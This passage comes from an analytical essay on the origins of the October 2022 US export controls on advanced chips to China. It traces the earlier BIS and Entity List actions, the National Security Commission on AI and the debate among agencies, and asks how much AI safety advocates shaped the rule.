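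Almost every advanced chip in the world meets the first condition, so the second decides which sales need a licence. In 2022 BIS kept the first condition and replaced Huawei in the second with the new rule's wider targets, which required no new law. By the end of 2020 BIS had already solved the hardest legal problem in the 2022 rule, how to stop a Taiwanese factory from selling to a Chinese customer, through a case about Iran sanctions and telecoms networks.

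Having the tool didn't commit the US government to using it against a whole country. According to Saeed, the Pentagon vetoed a 2020 proposal to tighten export controls, even though the controls were supposed to protect it, because it worried that its suppliers would lose the sales that pay for their research.

### ASML's machines and the SMIC listing

The Trump administration was also trying to stop China from making advanced chips. The most important machines for this use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength lets them print finer patterns on silicon than older machines can. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen's December 2025 testimony, cites a report that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered one in April 2018.

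The United States stopped SMIC from getting the machine by persuading the Dutch government to withhold an export licence, a decision that the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves to each member. The legal authority was therefore Dutch, and Washington published no rule that would have required it to give reasons. Allen argues that without this step Chinese firms might now be level with the world's best chipmakers. The restriction applied to any sale of the machine to China, so a Chinese firm could not have avoided it by changing its name.

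In December 2020, in the Trump administration's last weeks, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List under the 2018 act. By default, it would deny licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. BIS cited military-civil fusion and the risk that SMIC's technology would help modernise the Chinese military. Steinfeld calls the listing the most explicit step yet in treating China's access to advanced chips as a security threat, separately from its access to older ones.

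The 10-nanometre line was close to the old practice of keeping China two generations behind. TSMC was then beginning mass production at 5 nanometres, and if 14, 10, 7 and 5 count as successive generations, the limit was meant to keep SMIC about three behind. Unlike the old target, though, the line was fixed, so it would become stricter as the rest of the world advanced. The words "uniquely required" also weakened the limit considerably, because many machines can make both old and new generations of chips, and those fell outside the presumption of denial.

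### What the trend predicts for 2022

Safety advocates had little or nothing to do with most of this. CSET opened only in 2019, after the supercomputer ban, the ZTE and Jinhua cases, the 2018 act and the start of the pressure on the Dutch. Going by the date alone, it could have had some influence on the decisions of 2020. But the Huawei rule closed gaps in a listing from the year before, and the SMIC listing followed years of official concern about Chinese chipmaking. Rivalry with China, sanctions enforcement and the protection of American industry are enough to explain both.

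That supports part of the confound argument. Rivalry was producing chip restrictions by itself, so more restrictions in 2022 are not in themselves evidence that advocates mattered. Bradford, Li and Waxman note in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that most accounts of the contest already explain it by threats and power. They add that American institutions favour export controls run by the executive over large-scale industrial policy, so on their account the choice of export controls needs no special explanation either.

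The trend implies different things for 2022 depending on the type of restriction. The last column below is a rough judgement of what an observer could have expected at the end of 2020.

| Type of restriction | Position at the end of 2020 | Expected by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Named organisations | Huawei, SMIC, supercomputing centres and many others listed | More names, almost certainly |
| Goods made abroad | Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule | Similar rules for other named organisations, probably |
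| Chipmaking equipment | No extreme ultraviolet machines for China; a 10-nanometre line for SMIC | A stricter line covering more fabs, probably |
| AI chips | Licences for listed buyers; most commercial buyers free to import | Licences for more buyers; a limit on the whole country unclear |

The first prediction came true in April 2021, when the new Biden administration listed seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations, including four national centres (named in Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). BIS had also used the list on human rights grounds, adding 28 Chinese organisations in October 2019 over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations to the Entity List* (2019). This group overlapped only partly with the 28 organisations in the 2022 rule.

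The prediction about equipment was also fairly accurate. BIS turned the SMIC listing into the 2022 equipment controls by raising the threshold from 10 to 16/14 nanometres, closing the "uniquely required" loophole and applying the rule to every advanced fab in China. Each change was a fairly obvious fix to a rule the Trump administration had already written.

The limit on AI chips is harder to extrapolate from the earlier trend. At the end of 2020, a Chinese internet company with no known military links could generally buy Nvidia's best GPUs without a licence. Nearly all the restrictions on chip buyers since 2015 had depended on who the buyer was. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the first Trump administration's approach as mostly "actor-based" and says that the Biden administration strengthened controls based on the technology and the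 country. The trend can account for the whole rule only if it explains that change.

### Could the trend have reached a countrywide limit anyway?

Controls on named buyers kept failing, and each failure strengthened the case for a wider rule. The Congressional Research Service gives two examples. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and BIS never added Honor to the Entity List, so Honor could deal with American suppliers again. Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to the National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021, even though the university was on the Entity List throughout that period.

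The reason for listing SMIC also applied to other Chinese companies. If military-civil fusion makes a commercial chipmaker a military risk, it is hard to say why a commercial data centre is safe. BIS had started to act on this reasoning in 2020, when it tightened the rules on sales to Chinese military companies and stopped waiving licences for goods that those companies said were for civilian use. CoCom's controls had also gradually shifted from military customers to the technology itself, and people worried about AI played no part in that shift.

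The pandemic may also have contributed to the shift from restricting companies to restricting countries, for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that shortages of goods made the Biden administration pay less attention to individual Chinese firms and more to China's place in global supply chains.

But these arguments are easier to make after 2022 than before. The trend consists of only a handful of restrictions, which were consistent with several different later policies. In 2019 BIS responded to a proven evasion by adding an alias to its list of forbidden customers. The government had relaxed the older speed limits on computers when they became costly to American industry. It had not used its power to control AI as an emerging technology in more than two years, and the Pentagon had just blocked tighter restrictions. Someone in December 2020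 could have predicted from all this that commercial AI chips would stay on sale in China, with a longer list of forbidden customers.

The trend also points toward tighter restrictions without showing when they would have come. If evasion of the lists of restricted buyers had led to a countrywide limit on AI chips only in 2024 or 2025, Chinese companies could have bought a great many GPUs in the extra two or three years. A later rule might also have been designed differently. The old computer controls counted operations per second, and nothing in the restrictions up to 2020 suggests a threshold that also measures how fast chips exchange data.

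The history before 2021 explains most of the equipment controls and the longer lists of restricted entities, and it provided the legal authority for the other controls. It made a countrywide limit on AI chips plausible, but not likely by October 2022. If safety advocates made a large difference to the rule, it was probably in helping to bring about that limit.

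## Defence and congressional interest in AI before 2021

The Pentagon was treating AI as a decisive military technology years before CSET opened in 2019, and Congress soon took the same view. That may explain the countrywide limit on AI chips, but armed forces can want AI for themselves without trying to keep it from anyone else. The claim that the 2022 rule was coming anyway needs evidence that defence officials or Congress wanted to deny AI to China, and ideally that they wanted to do so by restricting chips.

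### The Pentagon's plans to use AI

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for what became the Third Offset Strategy. An offset, in Pentagon usage, is a technological lead that makes up for an enemy's greater numbers. Planners counted nuclear weapons in the 1950s as the first, and precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s as the second. By 2014 China and Russia also had precision weapons. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, led the search for a third offset and focused heavily on AI, especially on pairing soldiers with machines that could sort information faster than people can. The Pentagon's 2017 budget request included about $18 billion over five years for the strategy, only part of it for AI.

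In April 2017 Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's staff and contractors labelled objects such as vehicles in old footage and trained image-recognition models on the labels. Some intelligence units were using the models by the end of the year. Google was one of the contractors. Thousands of its employees objected to working on a weapon of war, and in June 2018 the company said it wouldn't renew the contract.

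The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that same month to spread projects like Maven across the armed services. For fiscal year 2020 it asked Congress for $927 million for AI and machine learning, including $208 million for the new centre. In February 2019 it published a summary of its AI strategy, which cited Chinese and Russian military investment as a reason to move quickly. The strategy focused on putting AI into service, training staff, and working with companies and allies. The Pentagon also promised to lead in "AI safety", meaning systems that work reliably and lawfully.

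These programmes are good evidence that the military wanted to use AI, but weaker evidence that it wanted to deny AI to China. The Pentagon did have a motive for export controls, because an offset is a lead over a rival, and slowing the rival helps to preserve it. But when a proposal for tighter controls came up in 2020, the Pentagon vetoed it to protect its suppliers' sales.

### Early efforts to keep technology from China

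The best-known early defence study of how to deny China American technology was *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, which Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh wrote in January 2018 for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office. They described how China acquired this technology by investing in start-ups, as well as by theft and other routes. Their main recommendations included stricter screening of foreign investment, which Congress enacted in August 2018 in the same defence bill as the Export Control Reform Act.

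The study gives less support to a chip ban. *Blueprint for Action* (2021), by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), cites it to explain why investment screening can help where export controls historically haven't. A Chinese investor can buy a stake in a young company before it has a product that export controls could cover.

President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI came closer to a policy of denial. Most of it concerned research, data and training, but it also ordered a plan to protect the American advantage in AI against rivals. Members of Congress pressed specifically for export controls. Abdelhady (2020), in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*, quotes an October 2019 letter to the Commerce Secretary from Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, who complained about the delay in identifying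 technologies to control while China was "sprinting ahead to acquire critical technology by any means necessary". Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Charles Schumer, a Democrat, wrote to the secretary about the same delay the next month.

All three had long criticised Beijing, which could explain their letters without any concern about AI risk. They wanted the department to use the 2018 law faster, but did not ask for a limit on AI chips. The one AI control the department issued, in January 2020, applied to software for analysing geospatial imagery, a task similar to Maven's.

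### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the commission, known as NSCAI, in the same 2018 defence bill and asked it for advice on the "methods and means" of developing AI for the country's security and defence. The mandate also covered competitiveness, research funding, training, ethics and the risks of military use. According to NSCAI's *Organizational Documents* (2020), the final report was due in October 2020, but Congress later extended the commission by a year, to October 2021.

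Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and its vice-chair was Work, who had left the Pentagon in 2017. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) lists all 15 members, and the table groups them by main background.

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Technology companies and investors | Eric Schmidt (Google), Safra Catz (Oracle), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andrew Jassy (Amazon Web Services), Gilman Louie (venture capital), Andrew Moore (Google Cloud) |
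| Defence and intelligence | Robert Work and Katharina McFarland (both former Pentagon officials), Christopher Darby (In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies) |
| Universities and laboratories | Steve Chien (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Kenneth Ford (Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International) |
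| Communications regulation | Mignon Clyburn (formerly of the Federal Communications Commission) |
| Think tank | Jason Matheny (CSET) |

Nine of the 15 came from industry or defence. The companies also had a stake in military demand for computing, as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all competed for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. That might have made their executives keen on military AI, but it gave them no obvious reason to want limits on exports.

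The staff also had strong government ties. NSCAI's *Draft Preliminary Report* (2020), a 2019 draft that later became public, puts the staff at about 20 people. According to Yll Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director*, government departments lent the commission both civilian and military personnel. Bajraktari himself had served under Robert Work at the Pentagon.

The commission paid little attention to AI risk at first. Congress had told it to consider international humanitarian law and the danger that military AI could escalate a conflict. In August 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained the commission's four-page initial report through a freedom of information request and complained that the report mentioned neither (EPIC, *U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue*, 2019).

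### The 2019 and 2021 recommendations

At a meeting in May 2019, the commissioners agreed to include any recommendations ready by November in the interim report, in time to influence the defence bill for fiscal year 2021, according to NSCAI's *May 20 Plenary Materials* (2020). They released the report on 4 November.

The commission's recommendations already included controls on chipmaking equipment. Abdelhady quotes its reasoning that American, Japanese and Dutch dominance of these machines gave the three countries an advantage in the chips that AI depends on. To preserve that advantage, the commission recommended that the United States impose controls both alone and with allies. It also wanted more research spending, partly to offset the harm to American companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association welcomed the research funding and the proposals on training in *Congressional Commission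 Highlights Priorities for Advancing AI* (2019).

Elsewhere in the interim report, the commission was cautious about restrictions. It said they must be "narrowly tailored, linked to specific threats" and must support American leadership in research and business.

The commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021, and much of it was about using AI. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), the commission wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and non-defence spending on AI research to double every year to reach $32 billion in 2026. Only one of the 16 chapters listed in NSCAI's *The Final Report* was devoted to technology protection, which included export controls.

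NSCAI's *Technology Protection* chapter was more open about denying technology to competitors than the interim report had been. The commission argued that export controls should also "slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries" in sensitive technologies with defence uses. It wanted the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse export licences by default for two types of machine that print patterns on silicon. These were extreme ultraviolet machines and older argon fluoride immersion machines, which shine longer-wavelength light through a thin layer of water.

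Adding immersion machines was a large step because China could still buy them. Only extreme ultraviolet machines were off limits, as van Gerven notes in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. The commission was mainly concerned with immersion machines that could make chips at 16 nanometres and below. It expected the controls to complicate repairs in China's existing fabs and make it hard for China to build cutting-edge ones. The commission would have waited to see how existing controls were working, and whether the allies agreed, before restricting other tools.

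The commission asked for much less on the AI chips themselves. It proposed that sellers of very high-end chips certify that Chinese buyers wouldn't use them for designated human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance, and send BIS a quarterly list of sales. It said this would not substantially delay sales, and conceded that such controls wouldn't stop a determined adversary from getting the technology. It also warned against "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors", which it thought could weaken American chipmaking overall.

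### A misdated sentence

In his first Jacobin article, Jacob Davis quoted the call by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) for the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in the most advanced microelectronics. He attributed the quotation to a 2019 report, but it comes from the commission's final report of March 2021, as the summary *Final Report presents the NSCAI’s strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021) confirms.

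The error makes the sentence look about 16 months older than it is. It doesn't ruin Davis's argument about timing, because the commission did recommend equipment controls in 2019. But the correct date makes it more likely that the sentence reflects CSET's influence. In November 2019 CSET was less than a year old. By March 2021 it had published a body of work on China and chips, and the commission was citing it.

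The sentence also calls for funding and incentives to keep several sources of cutting-edge chip production in the United States. Work explained the worry behind this when the commission presented the report. In remarks reproduced by WestExec, a Washington consulting firm, he said "we're 110 miles away from going two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind". The 110 miles is the distance between China and Taiwan, whose factories supply much of the world's advanced hardware. Building fabs in America would reduce that danger. Export controls alone would not, though the commission did present the equipment controls as a way to help maintain the two-generation lead.

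### How far the commission supports the confound argument

The commission's origins and membership suggest that rivalry and military demand were enough to put chip controls on the agenda. Congress created it as a defence project, and most of its members and at least some of its staff came from the institutions we would expect. Its equipment proposal also had precedents. The Trump administration had been pressing the Dutch over extreme ultraviolet machines since 2018, before the commission first met, and American officials had tried to stay two generations ahead of China around 2001.

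NSCAI's finding that the departments in charge of export controls lacked the technical staff to design good rules also fits the confound argument. The Commerce Department had an outside committee of specialists on emerging technology, but it didn't meet between June 2018 and May 2020. The government therefore had good reason to recruit people who understood chips, whatever had first made them interested in AI.

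But the commission isn't a clean example of defence demand arising without safety advocates, because Matheny, CSET's founding director, had worked on existential risk at Oxford as well as running the intelligence agencies' research arm. Parts of the interim report fit his concerns. The commission wrote that AI's effects might range from benign to "existentially threatening", and warned that countries could lower their safety standards to field systems sooner. These passages are weak evidence of his influence, since military planners worry about accidents too. The commission also set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual tasks people can, in favour of narrower systems, and an author preoccupied with existential risk would probably have given it more room.

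CSET's research is easier to trace in the final report. The commission cited a January 2021 paper by Saif Khan, then at CSET, both for the capabilities of the two types of machine and for other equipment that the government might restrict later. Khan may have persuaded the commission to add immersion machines, or the staff may have settled on them first and used his paper for the technical details. Drafts from late 2020 could show which came first. The commission had backed equipment controls more than a year before the paper came out, so any influence the paper had was probably on how far the controls should go.

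Congress had asked the commission how to keep America ahead in AI, and its members included a former deputy defence secretary and the director of CSET. Even without Matheny and CSET, it would probably have recommended some controls on equipment. There is much weaker evidence that the countrywide limit on AI chips would have happened without them. Nineteen months before the rule that imposed this limit, the commission recommended that American companies keep selling AI chips to China, subject to a certificate and a quarterly report.

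## How the October 2022 decision was made

The October 2022 rule was largely the work of the technology directorate of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. This small group in the new Biden administration was already working on export controls against China when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its final report in March 2021.

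Most of the evidence about the decision comes from two sets of interviews. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia spoke to 33 former Biden officials for a Carnegie Endowment (2026) report, *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*. The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. Chivvis and Hsia concede that some of the people they interviewed may have exaggerated their own role. They base their account of the chip decision mainly on three former White House officials and take most of the opposing case from one former Treasury official, so the account probably favours the side that won.

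### From the transition to the rule

Tarun Chhabra, who had come from CSET, ran the directorate. Chris McGuire, a State Department civil servant who had led research at NSCAI, joined him. They worked with the NSC's economics staff to look for chokepoints, meaning goods that China needed and only the United States and its allies could supply, and for legal powers to block their sale to China. McGuire told The Wire China that the chip supply chain offered a chokepoint and that the Trump administration had already shown the legal tools worked.

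According to The Wire China, officials were told to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment as early as the transition before Biden took office, and the limit on AI chips extended that plan. The Trump administration's restrictions explain most of the equipment controls, but the extension to AI chips still needs explaining.

Chivvis and Hsia trace the decision to the team's assumption that AI capabilities would grow exponentially as developers used more computing power. On that assumption, a small restriction at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects years later, so the team had reason to act quickly. The directorate worked through the risks with the Pentagon and the White House science office, and it had informal contacts at the leading AI companies. Pentagon officials also worried that China's armed forces were catching up.

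The same belief undermined the old practice of keeping China two generations behind. Chinese developers could connect many older chips to match the compute of a smaller number of new ones if they could pay for the extra hardware and electricity, and most officials assumed they could. The belief also made a list of military buyers look inadequate, since a commercial data centre can train the same model as a military one. Chhabra later defended the change on historical grounds too. He said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that CoCom had never meant to let the Soviets stay just two generations behind, and that the practice became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when America had no comparable enemy.

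By the summer of 2021 the directorate had put its approach into an internal strategy paper, and the NSC's cabinet-level Principals Committee approved it. An initial plan for the controls was ready late that year. An anecdote in The Wire China supports that date. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States shouldn't treat Russia the way it was preparing to treat China. He meant the foreign direct product rule, which officials had prepared for China but used first against Russia, in February 2022.

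The Wire China reports that Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022, but Chivvis and Hsia describe a final decision repeatedly delayed by arguments among agencies and lobbying by companies. Both accounts could be right if Biden approved the controls in principle and left the agencies to argue over the details. He gave officials mixed instructions, telling them to "use a scalpel" on the export controls but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more generally.

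US officials also spent much of the year in talks with the Netherlands and Japan. They wanted both governments to restrict their own equipment makers, and neither was keen. On 26 August 2022 the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and it issued the full rule six weeks later.

### The dispute between agencies

According to Chivvis and Hsia, all the agencies accepted that the United States needed some new controls, but they disagreed about how far to go and how well the controls would work. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department favoured broad restrictions. The Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury were more cautious, and the Treasury was the most vocal.

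Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did. They thought Washington would have some leverage in negotiations over AI as long as Chinese AI ran on American hardware. A ban, in their view, would push Beijing to build its own chip industry, and the United States might end up facing a China that was just as capable but no longer depended on it. These officials didn't trust Beijing, which they knew had stolen intellectual property and broken promises, but they gave more weight to economic interdependence.

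The directorate replied that Beijing was already trying to replace American chips, so the dependence would end anyway. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that Chinese firms typically buy a technology until they can make it, then push out the foreign supplier. In his view, China's leaders had decided that relying on America was too risky after the first Trump administration acted against ZTE and Huawei.

That is a good argument against expecting the dependence to be permanent, but the Treasury's argument required only a few years of dependence. Rasser and Wolf consider a related case for waiting, that American leverage would grow if training AI models kept requiring more compute. They doubt that anyone could have timed this well, because nobody could forecast China's progress reliably and researchers might find ways to train models with less compute. These uncertainties weaken both the Treasury's case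 and the directorate's, which also relied on the growth in compute continuing.

Commerce had a more practical objection, which was that the US would be acting without its allies. In December 2021 Reuters (2021) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the Pentagon wanted to close the loopholes in the SMIC listing and that some Commerce officials were trying to stop it. Days later, *Shares of China's largest chipmaker sink to lowest close* (Leonard and King, 2021) reported that officials would discuss the matter at an NSC meeting on 16 December. One option was to replace "uniquely required" with "capable for use", which would stop SMIC from buying machines that could make both advanced and older chips. The Pentagon and the NSC were willing to do this without allies, but Commerce wanted allies to join because otherwise Tokyo Electron and other foreign firms could take the business that American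 companies lost. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that controls which allies don't match are "not effective".

In 2020 the Pentagon had vetoed tighter export controls to protect its suppliers' sales, but less than two years later it was proposing some itself. This is the best evidence from the period that the demand for restrictions didn't come only from the White House. But the December stories concern one company's access to equipment and don't mention a limit on AI chips. The omission isn't strong evidence that the chip limit came later, because officials were hiding the scale of their plans from China.

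Commerce wasn't uniformly cautious either. Raimondo chose Alan Estevez to run BIS, and he had spent most of his long career at the Pentagon, where he was at one point the second-ranking weapons buyer. In *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), held at the Washington think tank CNAS three weeks after the rule, he said that he didn't balance trade against national security, and that Raimondo had asked him to take the job partly because he thought that way. So the official in charge of issuing the rule agreed with the broad approach.

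Officials also remember heavy lobbying, which one NSC official described to Chivvis and Hsia as a "scorched-earth campaign" by companies such as Nvidia. It is unclear how much of this came before the 2022 rule. The Wire China says the rule surprised Nvidia, which would be odd if the company had been fighting it for months. The official may have been thinking of later lobbying, such as that over the 2023 revision.

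Accounts of how the equipment makers responded also conflict. Chivvis and Hsia describe them as more supportive than the chip designers because they sold less to China. But The Wire China reports that the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, protested that the restrictions helped their foreign rivals. One person familiar with their talks with the administration thought the companies had cleverly cooperated up to a point, convincing officials that narrow rules would be enough while they went on doing a lot of business in China.

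Biden eventually sided with the NSC. He thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. The cautious agencies still got some of what they wanted. The arguments delayed the rule, and officials decided to revise the controls every year rather than settle everything at once. The 2022 equipment controls also applied only to American machines with no foreign equivalent, about 11 tools by Estevez's count. That partly met Commerce's objection, because no foreign company could immediately supply a substitute.

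### How much Pelosi's visit to Taiwan mattered

On 2 August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by sending almost 200 military aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone over the following week, deploying more than a dozen warships and firing missiles into the surrounding waters. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the October rule.

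A former official quoted in The Wire China similarly said that the exercises had created an "enabling environment". The official added that the controls weren't a direct response and that existing plans had simply become more urgent. This quotation and the earlier one are so alike that they may come from the same person, in which case they should count as one piece of evidence.

The official's wording implies that the plan already existed when Pelosi landed, and the dates are consistent with that. Her visit could explain why senior officials finally accepted the diplomatic damage, since relations with Beijing had just become much worse anyway, but it can't explain why the rule covered AI chips or all of China.

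US officials had other reasons to act that autumn. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Rasser and Wolf thought the arrival of new chips was "certainly a key factor". ETCentric's *U.S. Aims to Slow China Tech Progress with Chip Restrictions*, a digest of press coverage, instead places the turning point in July, when reports of SMIC's technical progress appeared. Talks with allies had also stalled. Estevez said allies kept telling Washington to show it had "skin in the game", and he called the rule a down payment. According to the NZ Herald, US officials said some allies wanted similar measures but feared Chinese retaliation.

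The August letter to Nvidia named the H100, so that chip is a better explanation for the letter than Pelosi's visit. Without the visit, the H100 would still have given officials a deadline, and the rule might have come a few months later, but probably not years later.

### The official reasons and what officials said afterwards

When Estevez defended the rule in October 2022, he said it was "purely about national security" and denied any wish to destroy China's economy. He gave much the same military and human rights reasons that appear in the rule. Asked whether the rule might hurt China's economy more than its army, he said that security would outweigh that concern and that the rule covered only a small, advanced part of the chip market.

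In September 2025, however, Chhabra told ChinaTalk that language-model development had been "a big focus" when the chip controls took effect. He said weapons were "the easiest thing for people to understand at the time", because computers that model nuclear explosions or help design weapons use the same chips. The chips were used for such work, he said, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

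By then Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic, an AI developer that campaigns for chip controls. That gave him a reason to present the rule as a far-sighted decision about language models, the company's product. He was also speaking almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when it was easy to remember having expected something like it. But he was admitting that the most persuasive public argument for his own policy hadn't been the main one. Officials don't usually volunteer that, so his account deserves some weight.

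The law before October 2022 partly supports him. Rasser and Wolf point out that the United States already banned exports to China that it knew were for weapons, and had long banned the export of chips designed for military use. The new controls therefore mostly affected ordinary commercial products. Officials could still have had military reasons for the new controls, since Chinese buyers had used shell companies to evade the older bans.

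The rule's design also fits Chhabra's account. BIS wrote a separate control for supercomputers and measured them partly in double precision, the kind of arithmetic that physical simulations usually need. If officials had cared only about nuclear modelling, that control would have covered much of the problem. The limit on AI chips took into account how fast a chip exchanges data with others, which matters for training large models. But chips in a supercomputer also have to exchange data, and the supercomputer control depended on the seller knowing where a shipment was going. A limit on the chips themselves could have caught shipments that the supercomputer control missed. The design therefore makes Chhabra's account more likely but doesn't prove it.

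Chivvis and Hsia go further and report that Biden officials saw technology restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence. Hindsight may have partly shaped this account, because they did their interviews in 2025, when the phrase was much more common in Washington. They also interviewed Chhabra, so their account and his aren't fully independent.

Even if Chhabra is right, a focus on language models doesn't imply a concern about AI safety, because an official could believe that these models would soon be powerful and worry only that China would have them first. When ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked how much the more extreme possibilities for AI had influenced policy, Chhabra talked about coding and cyber attacks. He gave military and economic reasons for wanting a lead and didn't mention systems escaping human control. Dean Ball, who helped write the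 second Trump administration's AI plan, also doubts the official justification. He told The Wire China that the military argument was "a nice lie" and that the controls were really about economic competition. He wasn't in the Biden administration, so he is a weaker witness to its motives than Chhabra.

### What would have happened without the NSC team

To estimate what the directorate added, suppose that Biden and Sullivan had staffed it with ordinary China specialists who had no strong views about compute, and that everyone else had stayed in place. The table lists the positions each group is known to have taken.

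| Group | Chipmaking equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| NSC technology directorate | Broad controls, without allies if necessary | A limit for all of China |
| Pentagon | Close the SMIC loopholes, without allies if necessary | Supported the NSC's broad approach |
| China hawks in Congress | Deny SMIC nearly everything advanced | Restrict sales to Chinese firms that design advanced chips |
| Commerce | Controls that allies would match | Cautious; in 2023 it wanted a looser limit than other agencies did |
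| Treasury | Cautious about broad controls | Keep China dependent on American technology |

Some major new restriction was very likely even without the team. The Pentagon had its own proposal, and Congress was pushing in the same direction. Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, had been asking for a stricter SMIC listing since December 2020, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC*. In a March 2022 letter to Raimondo, Rubio and McCaul (2022) asked her to set a threshold of 16 nanometres, replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing", and extend the foreign direct product rule to SMIC's equipment. BIS set its limit for logic chips at 16/14 nanometres that October. Even Commerce considered a wider ban on tools for SMIC at one point, though ITPro's *US seeks to ban shipments of chipmaking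 tools to China's SMIC* notes that officials hadn't yet drafted a formal proposal.

Even without the directorate, the chance of a major new chip or equipment control by the end of 2024 was, as a rough judgement, about nine in ten. The economic agencies might have gone on asking for more talks with allies, but they would have had to keep resisting controls through SMIC's progress in 2022, the Taiwan crisis and the arrival of ChatGPT. One reason for doubt is that the pressure for tighter controls had arguably achieved very little. Rubio and McCaul complained that BIS was refusing less than one percent of applications to sell technology to SMIC, and members of Congress can write letters for years without changing a regulation.

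The effect on timing is harder to judge, and without the team a narrower rule might even have come sooner. The Pentagon's proposal meant changing a few words in SMIC's listing. Officials could have made that change early in 2022 if they hadn't been preparing something much larger, of which the SMIC changes were only one part. That would explain why Rubio and McCaul were still waiting for an answer three months after the December meeting.

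Without the team, the more likely outcome was delay. Commerce resisted the Pentagon's proposal even with the NSC on the Pentagon's side, and it would have been in a stronger position if the White House had been neutral. It wanted to wait until allies agreed, which could have taken a long time. The Dutch and Japanese agreed to follow the American lead only in January 2023, after the United States had acted alone and the talks had sped up. Nobody else had a rule ready to issue when the Taiwan crisis came, either. Without the team, there was perhaps an even chance of stricter equipment controls by October 2022, and a limit on AI chips by then was much less likely.

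The team probably had its greatest influence on the scope of the AI chip limit. The December 2021 proposal and the letter from Rubio and McCaul were both about SMIC, an approach that would have left Nvidia free to sell GPUs to Chinese internet companies. Raimondo shared much of the Treasury's caution. When officials revised the limit in 2023, Commerce wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, until the other agencies and the White House overruled it. The president, who kept asking for narrowly targeted controls, might well have accepted a longer list of forbidden customers instead. The directorate had a reason to reject that option because its theory was about a country's total compute.

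The rule also needed people who could design it and get it through the government. Another team could have supported a countrywide limit and still failed to produce one. Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official under Biden, told The Wire China that deciding where to draw the line was "a fraught process". Former officials credit Chhabra with getting several departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said that he and his colleagues had stretched the existing law "as far as it could go".

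The best evidence against giving the directorate most of the credit is a letter that McCaul and Senator Tom Cotton sent on 13 April 2021, before the principals approved the strategy paper. The Washington Post had reported that Phytium, a supposedly civilian Chinese company, had used American software to design chips for supercomputers. McCaul and Cotton wanted a licence requirement for this software that would apply to every user under Chinese ownership, influence or control (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*). They criticised the "distinct drawbacks" of controls based on end users, according to Inside Defense. They also wanted to extend the Huawei rule to any Chinese company designing chips at 14 nanometres or below (Freifeld 2021).

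So two prominent hawks were already asking for restrictions based on the technology instead of the customer, for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Their request didn't go as far as the 2022 limit, because it concerned design software and companies that designed their own advanced chips. A Chinese company that only bought Nvidia's GPUs to train models could have kept buying them. But once Congress was arguing that lists of named buyers didn't work, a countrywide limit on the chips themselves was a fairly short step.

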